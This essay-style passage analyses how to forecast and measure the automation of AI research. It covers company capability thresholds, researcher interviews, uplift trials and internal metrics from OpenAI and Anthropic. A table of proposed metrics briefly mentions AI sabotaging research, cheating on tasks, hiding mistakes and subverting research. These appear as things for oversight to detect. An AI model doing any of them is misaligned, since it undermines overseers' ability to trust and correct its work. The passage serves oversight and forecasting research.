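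Such tests are slow and expensive, but developers can use them to design cheaper ones. A cheaper test can check for anything a model must be able to do to pass the limit evaluation, and a model that fails it probably lacks the dangerous capability. Passing a cheaper test proves little. Passing the limit evaluation isn't conclusive either, because a controlled test differs from the real world. But no harder practical test remains after that, so Karnofsky thinks developers should assume the model may well have the capability.

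A limit evaluation for AI research might give a system a real research budget, leave it to work alone for some months, and compare its results with those of the company's own team. Failing at a two-day project would be good evidence that the system would also fail this longer test.

Karnofsky made his rough damage estimates in conversation with experts and says that no detailed public analysis yet supports them. His tripwires also tend to come late, because a system that can do everything a top research team does has already reached the consequence that many forecasters want to be warned about. Tripwires suit a developer deciding when an expensive protection becomes unavoidable, but canaries are better for a forecaster who needs time. Karnofsky's cheap tests give some earlier warning, since a model will start passing them before it reaches the tripwire.

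### What researchers say would change their minds

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger did something close to the first step of the canary method. They invited 182 researchers to talk about the automation of AI research, and in August and September 2025 they interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from non-profits and the rest of industry.

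The interviewers asked which milestones would indicate a rapid acceleration, and what evidence would change the researchers' minds. Twenty-two of the 25 transcripts discuss this, and the most common answers were:

- Coding ability, which came up eight times. One professor said he would look for 10,000 lines of code without an error, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI models. Others preferred METR's time horizon, and one company researcher was waiting for it to reach 40 hours.
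- Existence proofs, five times. These are demonstrations that a system can do something at all, even unreliably, such as discovering a new algorithm or training a small model with very little human help.
- Growth in productivity, three times, up to the point where companies no longer need researchers.
- Uplift, also three times. One researcher suggested looking for a tenfold uplift among AI researchers.
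- A decision by companies to keep their best models to themselves, twice.

The company researcher who wanted a 40-hour horizon thought it might be five doublings away. He assumed one doubling every four months, which would take twenty months and put the milestone in about spring 2027. A predicted date makes a milestone more useful because a delay would give forecasters a reason to doubt the trend. If the milestone arrives on schedule, a forecaster who already believed in the trend has little to revise.

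Some of the best suggestions were each made by only one person. A doctoral student wanted to see an AI system propose a new idea for post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, and show that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters. An industry researcher wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. Both suggestions concern the bottleneck of judgement. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in large numbers.

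The number of mentions is a poor guide to a milestone's value. Coding may have come up most often because it is easy to picture and measure. The counts are also rough, because the first author sorted the answers without a second reader to check them, and because people who accept an invitation to discuss this subject probably take it more seriously than those who decline.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had watched progress up close and seen one objection after another fail. The more sceptical participants replied that companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Academics also said that academia rewards criticism, and that anyone there who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion might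 look like a crackpot.

An outsider can learn from the disagreement without deciding which group is right. If company researchers expect AI to produce valuable new research ideas within two years and sceptical academics don't, the appearance of such ideas in that time would have a high likelihood ratio in favour of the company researchers' view. The best milestones to watch are therefore ones that sceptics have said in advance they don't expect soon.

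These milestones may be hard to see. According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In the body of the paper, 20 gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half of them expected the models to stay internal, 20% expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. Field and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the lower figure of one half is safer to use for AI research in particular.

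Those who expected secrecy thought companies would want to protect their lead and have better uses for their chips. One estimated that $100,000 of computing power spent on AI research might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Others replied that companies need revenue and can't hold back a model while competitors sell theirs.

Some older plans for monitoring AI would work less well if companies kept their progress secret. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments track research papers, benchmarks and products on the market. They explicitly ruled out access to company information that an ordinary customer couldn't get. Such a system would catch changes in published research or products, but not a model that speeds up work inside the company that built it. Sarma and colleagues regard AI's effect on AI research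 as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and think companies could estimate it far better than outsiders relying on indirect signs. They also see why a company might not want to be the only one sharing its figures, since rivals and regulators would read them too.

The researchers disagreed about whether governments should set red lines, which are limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. A forecaster among them said the main difficulty is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A score on a particular test is easy to check but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but people can argue endlessly about whether it has happened.

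### The thresholds already on paper

Small differences in how a milestone is worded can change forecasts substantially. After OpenAI announced its research intern, the forecasting service FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the announcement met a stricter version of the milestone, largely because that version required the system to be "autonomous". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

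Her own definition of full automation rests on a thought experiment. If the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would be "slowed down by less than 25%". Cotra admits that the number is arbitrary, and she places it on a scale with three named points:

- Adequacy is the first moment when AI could make any progress at all without people, however slowly. Farming has never reached it, because tractors don't plant crops unless somebody operates them.
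- Parity comes when removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people would. People might still be better at many tasks.
- Supremacy comes when removing the people would speed the work up. Chess has reached this point, since a person adds nothing to a strong chess program.

Full automation lies somewhat beyond parity. Cotra thinks that AI research is close to adequacy and may already have reached it, but she doubts that anyone will notice when it does. No company would hand its research to systems that could barely keep it going. Her main definition is also hard to test, because no company will fire its staff to test it. A company could let agents run one line of research alone for a few months. Even a full trial would need a time limit, because models already in training would keep improving on benchmarks for a while after the researchers left.

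*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, describes a series of milestones in AI capability. The first is a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The technical definition requires that the company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as the best of them. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments. It is followed by a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any person at AI research, and then by artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best people at every mental task.

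The ladder's definitions separate coding from judgement, so a system can reach the first rung without having good research ideas. The scenario forecasts that research would go about five times faster at the first rung and 25 times faster at the second, but a shortage of chips could make the real figures much lower. In the summary that Field and colleagues gave their interviewees, the scenario moves within 2027 from AI that does research tasks under human direction to AI that improves itself faster than people can follow. If the rungs come that close together, the later ones are of little use as warnings.

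The companies began publishing their own thresholds in late 2023. Karnofsky points out that they did not explain how they chose the early ones, though he thinks they were right to publish quickly and improve the details later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, placed AI research in a wider category called model autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to copy itself and survive. The category's highest level included fully autonomous AI research, and the framework's example was a model that finds and confirms a way to halve the computing power needed for training.

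OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 made self-improvement a separate category with two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Either of two indicators is enough for Critical. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI takes a capability seriously only if it meets all five of the company's criteria.

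Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model would cross a threshold by either fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or causing a dramatic acceleration. In March 2025 Anthropic split these conditions into a lower and a higher level. It defined the acceleration in terms of effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in how efficiently the methods use it. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of such progress in one would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. The current threshold keeps the idea of two years' progress in one.

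Google DeepMind also separates automation from acceleration. Its first framework, in May 2024, had one level for a large acceleration, such as a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress, and another for full automation of research. By autumn 2025, the acceleration level required that AI had already been used to speed up progress substantially beyond its historical rate. The automation level required a model that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable total cost. FutureSearch reports that Google lists both levels as not reached for its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon.

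| Candidate | What has to happen | Who could observe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's full automation | The leading company fires its technical staff and progress is "slowed down by less than 25%" | Nobody directly; the company could run a partial trial | The decisive experiment will never take place |
| *AI 2027*: superhuman coder | AI does all the best engineer's coding, much faster and more cheaply | The company, and partly outside testers | Better coding may not speed up research much |
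| *AI 2027*: superhuman AI researcher and above | AI does the best researcher's whole job, then far surpasses it | The company | Comes late, and the rungs may follow one another quickly |
| OpenAI: High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | The company, through staff surveys and internal tests | People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them |
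| OpenAI: Critical | "A superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation in one-fifth of the 2024 time for several months | The company; outsiders see only released generations | Comes late, and "generation" is vague |
| Anthropic: earlier threshold | AI fully automates an entry-level remote researcher's work | The company | A junior job has no clear boundary, and AI may do nearly all of it for a long time |
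| Anthropic: current threshold | Two years of progress in one | The company, and outsiders with a good index | Depends on the baseline, and on separating AI's contribution from other causes |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | The company, and outsiders in part | Recognisable only after the acceleration has happened |
| Google DeepMind: automation | AI does all the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost | The company | One stubborn task could hold it back while research speeds up anyway |

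Automation and acceleration can each occur without the other, so it matters which one a threshold measures. Either one sets off Karnofsky's tripwire, which makes the danger harder to miss but a trigger for the wrong reason more likely, such as an acceleration caused by a larger supply of chips.

When a milestone is defined as a multiple of past progress, the choice of baseline matters as much as the multiple. If an index of AI progress rose by 10 points a year until the end of 2023, by 15 in 2024 and by 20 a year now, progress would be twice as fast as before 2024 but only a third faster than in 2024. OpenAI uses 2024 as its baseline, Karnofsky uses 2022–2024, and Anthropic's 2025 definition uses a period that began in 2018. METR already puts Anthropic's pace at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, so a different choice of years could determine whether the company has crossed a twofold threshold.

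OpenAI's fivefold standard is the most demanding of the company thresholds for acceleration, and it has attracted the sharpest criticism. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that both criteria for the Critical level would be met too late to be useful. The leading indicator requires a model that already does AI research better than the best people, and the lagging one requires several months of extreme acceleration. The arithmetic supports this objection, since three months at five times the 2024 pace equal fifteen months of progress at the old rate. A company that waited that long to be sure would have built about three more generations of models. The critique also objects that OpenAI never defines a "generational" improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the documentation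 for GPT-5.5.

The critique instead proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. This trigger would come earlier and be much less open to interpretation. But two months is about 350 working hours, and METR already finds that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. To tell whether a model had passed that threshold, evaluators would need many tasks that take skilled people months, and a way to score them.

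Sarma and colleagues suggest two simpler triggers for reconsidering long timelines: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. An outside evaluator could test for the first, though it concerns coding more than research. The second is ambiguous because a company could count lines of code, tasks or hours of work, and might pass 50% on one measure years before another. If the company kept to one method and published the figure regularly, the trend would be informative even if the 50% threshold meant little.

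The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, METR's model policy for smaller developers, defines the capability to watch for as automated AI research that could outpace safety and alignment measures. This describes the danger well, but because the definition includes a consequence, nobody can apply it without first forecasting how fast both AI and the safety measures will improve.

### Milestones outside AI research

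People treat many news events as signs of how fast AI is moving, even when the events aren't directly about automating AI research. Benchmark saturation is the most common of these signs and usually the weakest. It is public and has a clear date, but it happens so often that forecasters should expect more of it whether they predict fast or slow progress.

A benchmark deserves more attention if its questions are private, so that no developer has seen them, or if it resembles the work it is meant to measure. Both features make a test harder to pass by a shortcut. Researchers have built several tests that resemble AI research, including PaperBench, in which a model has to reproduce the results of published papers. Saturation of a test like that would show that AI can carry out research that someone else has planned, but not that it can plan research worth doing.

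Open mathematical problems are better protected against shortcuts, because a solution that nobody has found can't leak into the training data. Experts can also check a proof without trusting the company that announces it. Some researchers in the Field study named competition problems as existence proofs, but the organisers already have the answers to those. Success in mathematics is still limited evidence about AI research, because a system can quickly try thousands of approaches to a proof and discard the failures, whereas an idea about training may need days of testing on expensive chips. A company can also try its model on hundreds of problems and announce only the successes. A solved problem would be stronger evidence if the company had named it beforehand, and stronger still if the AI had chosen a problem that mathematicians agreed was worth solving.

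A new training method is the strongest of these candidates because it can directly improve AI capabilities. Epoch AI attributed the recent acceleration in AI capabilities to reasoning models, which came from a change in training. Anyone who recognised the importance of that change at the time would have had good reason to shorten their forecasts without waiting for AI to automate anything.

This milestone is hard to recognise. The doctoral student who wanted to see AI propose a post-training method also said that people often can't predict that an idea will transform a field before it does. Companies have reasons to keep such methods secret, and many promising ones work on small models but fail on large ones. His proposed milestone addresses some of these problems by requiring a test at a substantial size. It also requires that AI had the idea, so meeting it would be evidence about the bottleneck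 in AI research and not just a general sign of progress. A single success could still be luck, particularly if the system had proposed thousands of methods and people had picked out the one that worked. Luck would be a much less plausible explanation for several successes in a year if the system itself had chosen those methods before anyone tested them.

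## Measuring AI's contribution to AI research from the inside

A company can track an approaching milestone using evidence that outsiders lack, such as which jobs its staff give to AI agents, how often the agents succeed, and what people do with the time they save. OpenAI groups this evidence into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs are what goes into research, including people, chips, data and agents. The process is the work of turning these into better models, and the outputs are the improvements themselves.

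Inputs usually change first. A company can double its spending on agents in a month, but people take longer to change how they work, and a better model may not appear until months after that. Input figures therefore give the earliest warning, but also the weakest, since a company can spend the money and get very little for it.

### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from that. They sort them by how a company would collect them. Under OpenAI's three headings, they look like this:

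| Group | Metric | What a change could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | AI scores on research tasks, such as reproducing a paper or picking an idea to test | Whether AI could take over more of the work |
| Inputs | Trials comparing AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything |
| Inputs | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people, or giving some a large advantage over others |
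| Inputs | Division of computing power among training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Whether agents inside the company are doing more |
| Inputs | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing paid labour |
| Process | Staff surveys on how they use AI and how much time it saves | Which tasks and teams gain most |
| Process | AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run | Whether AI is taking over judgement |
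| Process | Software that tracks how researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing and checking agents |
| Process | Lists of what agents may do without approval | How much the company trusts them |
| Process | Defects in AI-made code and analysis, by how closely people reviewed it | Whether review is keeping up |
| Process | Tests of whether the company's monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | How well people could oversee the work |
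| Process | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating on a task or hiding mistakes | How much oversight the work needs |
| Process | Real incidents in which AI subverted research | The same, outside a test |
| Outputs | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods are improving |

Only the last of these metrics measures progress directly. If a company needs half as much computing power as a year ago to reach the same score, its methods have become twice as efficient. We would expect a run of unusually large gains if AI were producing better algorithms or data. But the metric doesn't show whether the best attainable score is rising, and some ideas save more computing power at a larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient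 at one size of training run and 26 times as efficient at a run thirty times larger. A company could therefore record a bigger gain from the same idea just by buying more chips.

To tell that a milestone is near, someone has to work out beforehand what these metrics would look like just before it. For example, just before AI can choose which research ideas deserve scarce computing power, mixed teams would stop beating AI on its own in the comparison trials. Staff would report adopting AI recommendations on large training runs with little change, and agents would be on the permission lists for starting such runs without anyone signing off. Researchers would also spend less of the day designing experiments and more reading what agents had done.

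A falling headcount is not a very reliable sign of AI's contribution, because AI makes researchers' labour more valuable as long as they do something essential that it can't. A company may therefore keep hiring researchers until shortly before it stops needing them. The division of computing power can mislead too. A security rule caused a large shift at OpenAI after the company restricted its Astra model on 7 August. In the following week, its chip allocation to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, according to its September report. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

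Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work are also rising, that is more worrying than either change alone. The most revealing metrics are often the ones companies will least want to publish. They rate staff surveys as low in commercial sensitivity, but AI's part in high-stakes decisions and the division of computing power as high, because rivals could work out a company's strategy from them. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry.

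### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's two reports from autumn 2026 cover several of these metrics, of which the input figures have grown fastest. By mid-August, the median member of the research staff was using more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices. By October, the median was $2,400 a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $23,000. According to iXBT, over two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen.

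List prices don't show what the agents cost OpenAI, and "researcher" in the September report includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The reports also count agent time in two ways. In August the research organisation as a whole got 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. In October each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, which includes weekends. The two figures therefore don't belong in one series. Neither figure measures what an agent achieved in its eight hours, which could be a week's worth of human work or nothing.

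The success rates are more informative. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI system review records of what researchers asked agents to do, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In its November report, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. A rough interpolation puts the agents' 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own work at a little over two hours.

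The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The rate was 35% for launching training runs, 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Some of these differences may reflect the length of the tasks as well as their difficulty. Even so, agents failed most of the time at several jobs that are necessary for developing a new model.

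OpenAI also sorted the work people asked agents to do, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, and technical help and the monitoring of runs grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. If AI were close to taking over research judgement, that fraction should be rising, unless researchers were slow to trust it with such work.

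Researchers at OpenAI have a channel where they ask other teams for technical help, and the number of posts there fell during 2026. Some teams that held office hours for stuck researchers saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. People seem to be taking these problems to agents instead. These declines are some of the more believable evidence because nobody set out to produce them or had much reason to make the channel look quiet. The number of experiments per experimenter also reached a record in August, but that is harder to interpret because OpenAI had many more chips than in 2025.

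The November report also covers who had the central ideas behind two recent models. According to Infobae, the researchers on pre-training credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, while models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the same day as the report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, the researchers on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

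This evidence comes from a few people's recollections, and those people chose which ideas counted as central. It may still be the most important evidence in either report, because it concerns the part of research that looked hardest to automate. In one of the three areas, AI's contribution went from none to some between two versions of a model. The same change in post-training over the next few models would be a much stronger sign than another doubling of agent use. Staff still think they are better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, but one pre-training researcher had no confidence that this would last.

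### Anthropic's three numbers

Anthropic's figures differ widely because they count different things. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August. Among the tasks Anthropic measured, Claude carried out none with full autonomy.

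Claude leads a task, in this sense, when it can complete most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Leading tasks is closer to automating research than writing code is, since a person may have decided what every line should do. The share of code Claude writes is also nearing its 100% limit, so it will barely change if Claude goes from writing routine code to designing the experiments.

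The index has a different weakness, because it relies on a cutoff and can jump when the underlying change is small. It rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, from under 1% in February. Suppose Claude could do 45% of each of a hundred tasks in February and 55% of each in August. The number of tasks meeting the standard of "most" would have risen from zero to a hundred. Anthropic could show how much the underlying work changed by publishing how much of each task Claude does, as well as how many tasks pass the cutoff.

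Comparing OpenAI's 46% with Anthropic's 26% doesn't show which company is ahead. OpenAI's figure is the success rate on tasks that people chose to give to an agent, while Anthropic's is a share of research work. OpenAI's success rate could be high or low regardless of how much of its research it gives to agents.

### Why researchers misjudge their own speed

Surveys are among the easiest metrics to collect, since a company could ask its researchers how much faster AI makes them. METR tested how well people can answer that question in a randomised trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly chose the jobs on which they could use AI tools. If the developers had chosen, they would have used AI for the jobs it was good at, making it look more helpful than it was.

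The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by about 20%. In fact, the tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer. They thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed, but the real figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

The slowdown itself is weak evidence about research at OpenAI or Anthropic today. The trial was small, the tools are long out of date, and the developers knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. But they misjudged their own speed even after doing the work, which is a reason to doubt any survey of this kind. A company can't correct its survey results just by dividing them by 1.5, because the error may change over time. Chan and colleagues point out that people may overrate a new tool because it is exciting and later underrate it because they expect more.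 People may also stop mentioning a task once AI does all of it, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. It reported in February 2026 that AI had cut working time by about 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by about 4% for new recruits. Both margins of error included zero effect. METR thought the real savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it. AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

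A randomised trial is the best way to measure uplift, but it gets harder to run as the tools become more valuable. Ordering staff to work without AI on randomly chosen tasks would slow a company's research for as long as the trial lasted.

OpenAI tried an easier approach, asking 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's output by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. This is far below the twelvefold increase that some Anthropic staff guessed for themselves. The calculation assumes that output is proportional to headcount, and the trade was hypothetical. But respondents were comparing agents with resources whose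 value they know, which is probably easier than estimating how much faster agents make them.

In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024. This comparison closely resembles the company's definition of High capability in self-improvement. The poll did not measure how much more the new model was worth to them.

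### From faster coding to faster research

An accurate figure for how much AI speeds up one kind of task doesn't by itself show how much it speeds up research as a whole. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. If the steps run in sequence and each project needs the same mix of work as before, the researcher completes projects about 1.8 times as fast (1 / 0.55), and even instantaneous coding would only double the pace.

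On those assumptions, code output can't more than double either, because each project contains the same amount of code as before. But Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. So either much of the new code is worth less than the old, or researchers have changed the mix of their work, perhaps by coding experiments they would once have skipped.

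Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, modeled how much research output would rise if researchers sensibly adjusted their mix of coding and other work as coding got faster. This is his own view, and others at METR disagree with it. His simplest model treats research output as the square root of code multiplied by all other work, with each taking half of a researcher's time before AI. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. With a fixed mix, making coding eight times faster would raise research output by a factor of only 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. The difference comes from using the extra code to get more out of each hour of other work.

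The square root assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate extent. It might do so less easily, as a left shoe can't replace a right one, or more easily, as margarine replaces butter. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when two things are poor substitutes and equals 1 in Kwa's simplest model. If *g* is how many times faster AI makes coding, the overall uplift *U* is

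*U* = (½*g*^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1)),

and code output rises by a factor of *g*^σ × *U*^(1−σ). At σ = 1 the first formula can't be used directly, but its limit is the square root of *g*. Setting the rise in code output to eight gives these results:

| How well code replaces other work | How much faster coding must be | Share of time then spent coding | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
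| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code requires an enormous speed-up in coding. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. This stability is partly luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to σ when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. Time-tracking software of the kind Chan and colleagues propose would show which row is most accurate.

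Kwa recognises that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower the result. His central estimate is about 2.5. It counts only agents' help with coding, so any help with other work would raise it.

The main objection is that the new lines of code aren't worth as much as the old ones. AI-written code tends to be wordy. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who worked both with and without access to AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they had it. With a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise becomes a 4.4-fold rise in equivalent code, and the simplest model gives an uplift of 2.1. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, thinks it possible that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. That would reduce the rise in equivalent code to roughly 2.5-fold and the uplift to about 1.6.

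Readers of Kwa's calculation raised other doubts. Much of Anthropic's new code may be for products rather than research. One reader who builds software with agents said his team can now test far more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. People may also write more code because it has become fun or the company counts it. Kwa replies that wordier AI code can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level. Code per person then rose to 5.8 times and eight times the old level within two quarters.

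This argument is fairly strong against wordiness, but it doesn't address low-value code, which people write more of as code becomes easier to produce. Anthropic could partly settle the question with data it already has. One proposal is to have an AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, which would show how much padding each contains. Until someone does this, any uplift between about 1.5 and 3 seems compatible with the eightfold rise.

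Even an uplift of 2.83 for every researcher wouldn't make Anthropic's research go 2.83 times as fast, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, that the pace of research could be roughly the labour speed-up raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power raised to the power 0.45. With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

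So Kwa's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's effect on its overall pace was "well short of" a sustained doubling, and not far from METR's later figure of 1.9. This agreement is only weak evidence that the estimate is right, because the exponents are a guess and METR used a different method for a later period.

### Where the numbers go wrong

Researchers delegate different tasks as agents change, and this alone can raise or lower the overall success rate. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve writing code for running models. If monitoring makes up a fifth of requests and coding the rest, the overall rate is about 36%. If monitoring grows to half, the overall rate rises to 52%, though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase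 in its own success rate. Such changes can also hide some of the improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder jobs.

A related problem is that benchmarks leave out messy work that a computer can't mark. Naam argues that the resulting gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason to prefer data from real work, though a few months is a short period, and the changing mix of tasks affects those data too. Naam's comparison also leaves out most of Anthropic's work, because the company hasn't published equally detailed figures.

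People do some tasks only because AI makes them quick. Suppose an agent takes one hour to build a chart that would have taken a person ten. Counting this as nine hours saved overstates the benefit if nobody would have spent more than an hour on the chart. Adding up such savings can produce a huge apparent uplift even when research goes only slightly faster.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. Chan and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had already saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. A company in that position has to write harder tests or rely on its staff's opinions, just when measuring the model's abilities matters most.

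AI raters create an error that is harder to see. Both companies use AI to judge AI's work, OpenAI for its success rates and Anthropic for its index, because there are too many task records for people to read. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Suppose agents really succeed on 30% of tasks all year, and the rater recognises every success. If it also passes 5% of the failures in spring, the measured success rate is 33.5%. If the agents' failures become more convincing and it passes 20% of them by autumn, the measured rate rises to 44%. A company can guard against this by having people check a random sample of the rater's judgements each month and publishing how often they disagree with it.

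The most common mistake is to treat activity as a measure of progress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that "output" for the typical research employee at OpenAI has risen 124-fold since December. This probably refers to the amount of text that agents generate, since it can't mean 124 times as many discoveries. Lines of code and numbers of experiments are closer to research, but people can produce more of both without learning more. Once a company publicises such a figure, its staff also have a reason to push it up.

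A final weakness is that the figures could change little just as research speeds up sharply. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might automate nearly all of research while one human task, such as setting the direction, still limited the overall pace. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the steps run in sequence, and there are always enough chips. Research then goes 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about nine, times as fast. If AI then takes over the last 10% with the same speedup, research goes a hundred times as fast, even though the share of automated work has risen by only ten percentage points. That is less than half the rise that Anthropic's index showed between February and August.

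## Checking a claim that a threshold has been crossed

Internal figures can mislead in either direction, so somebody needs to check a company's claim that it has or hasn't crossed a threshold. Outsiders can rarely repeat the measurements, because the company holds the models and the records, but they can ask how the measurements were made and whether the results support the claim. Anthropic is the better documented case, because METR reviewed its claims in May 2026 and again, with much more access, in the autumn.

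### A conclusion without enough evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. The claim covered research in any field and applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and all of Anthropic's less capable models. METR replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a small survey, one answer can matter. Suppose twenty staff are surveyed and all are recorded as saying that a model couldn't replace a junior researcher. Even if they are a random sample, up to 14% of all staff could disagree and there would still be at least a 5% chance of getting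 that result. If one of the twenty never answered and would have said yes, the same test gives a limit of about 22%.

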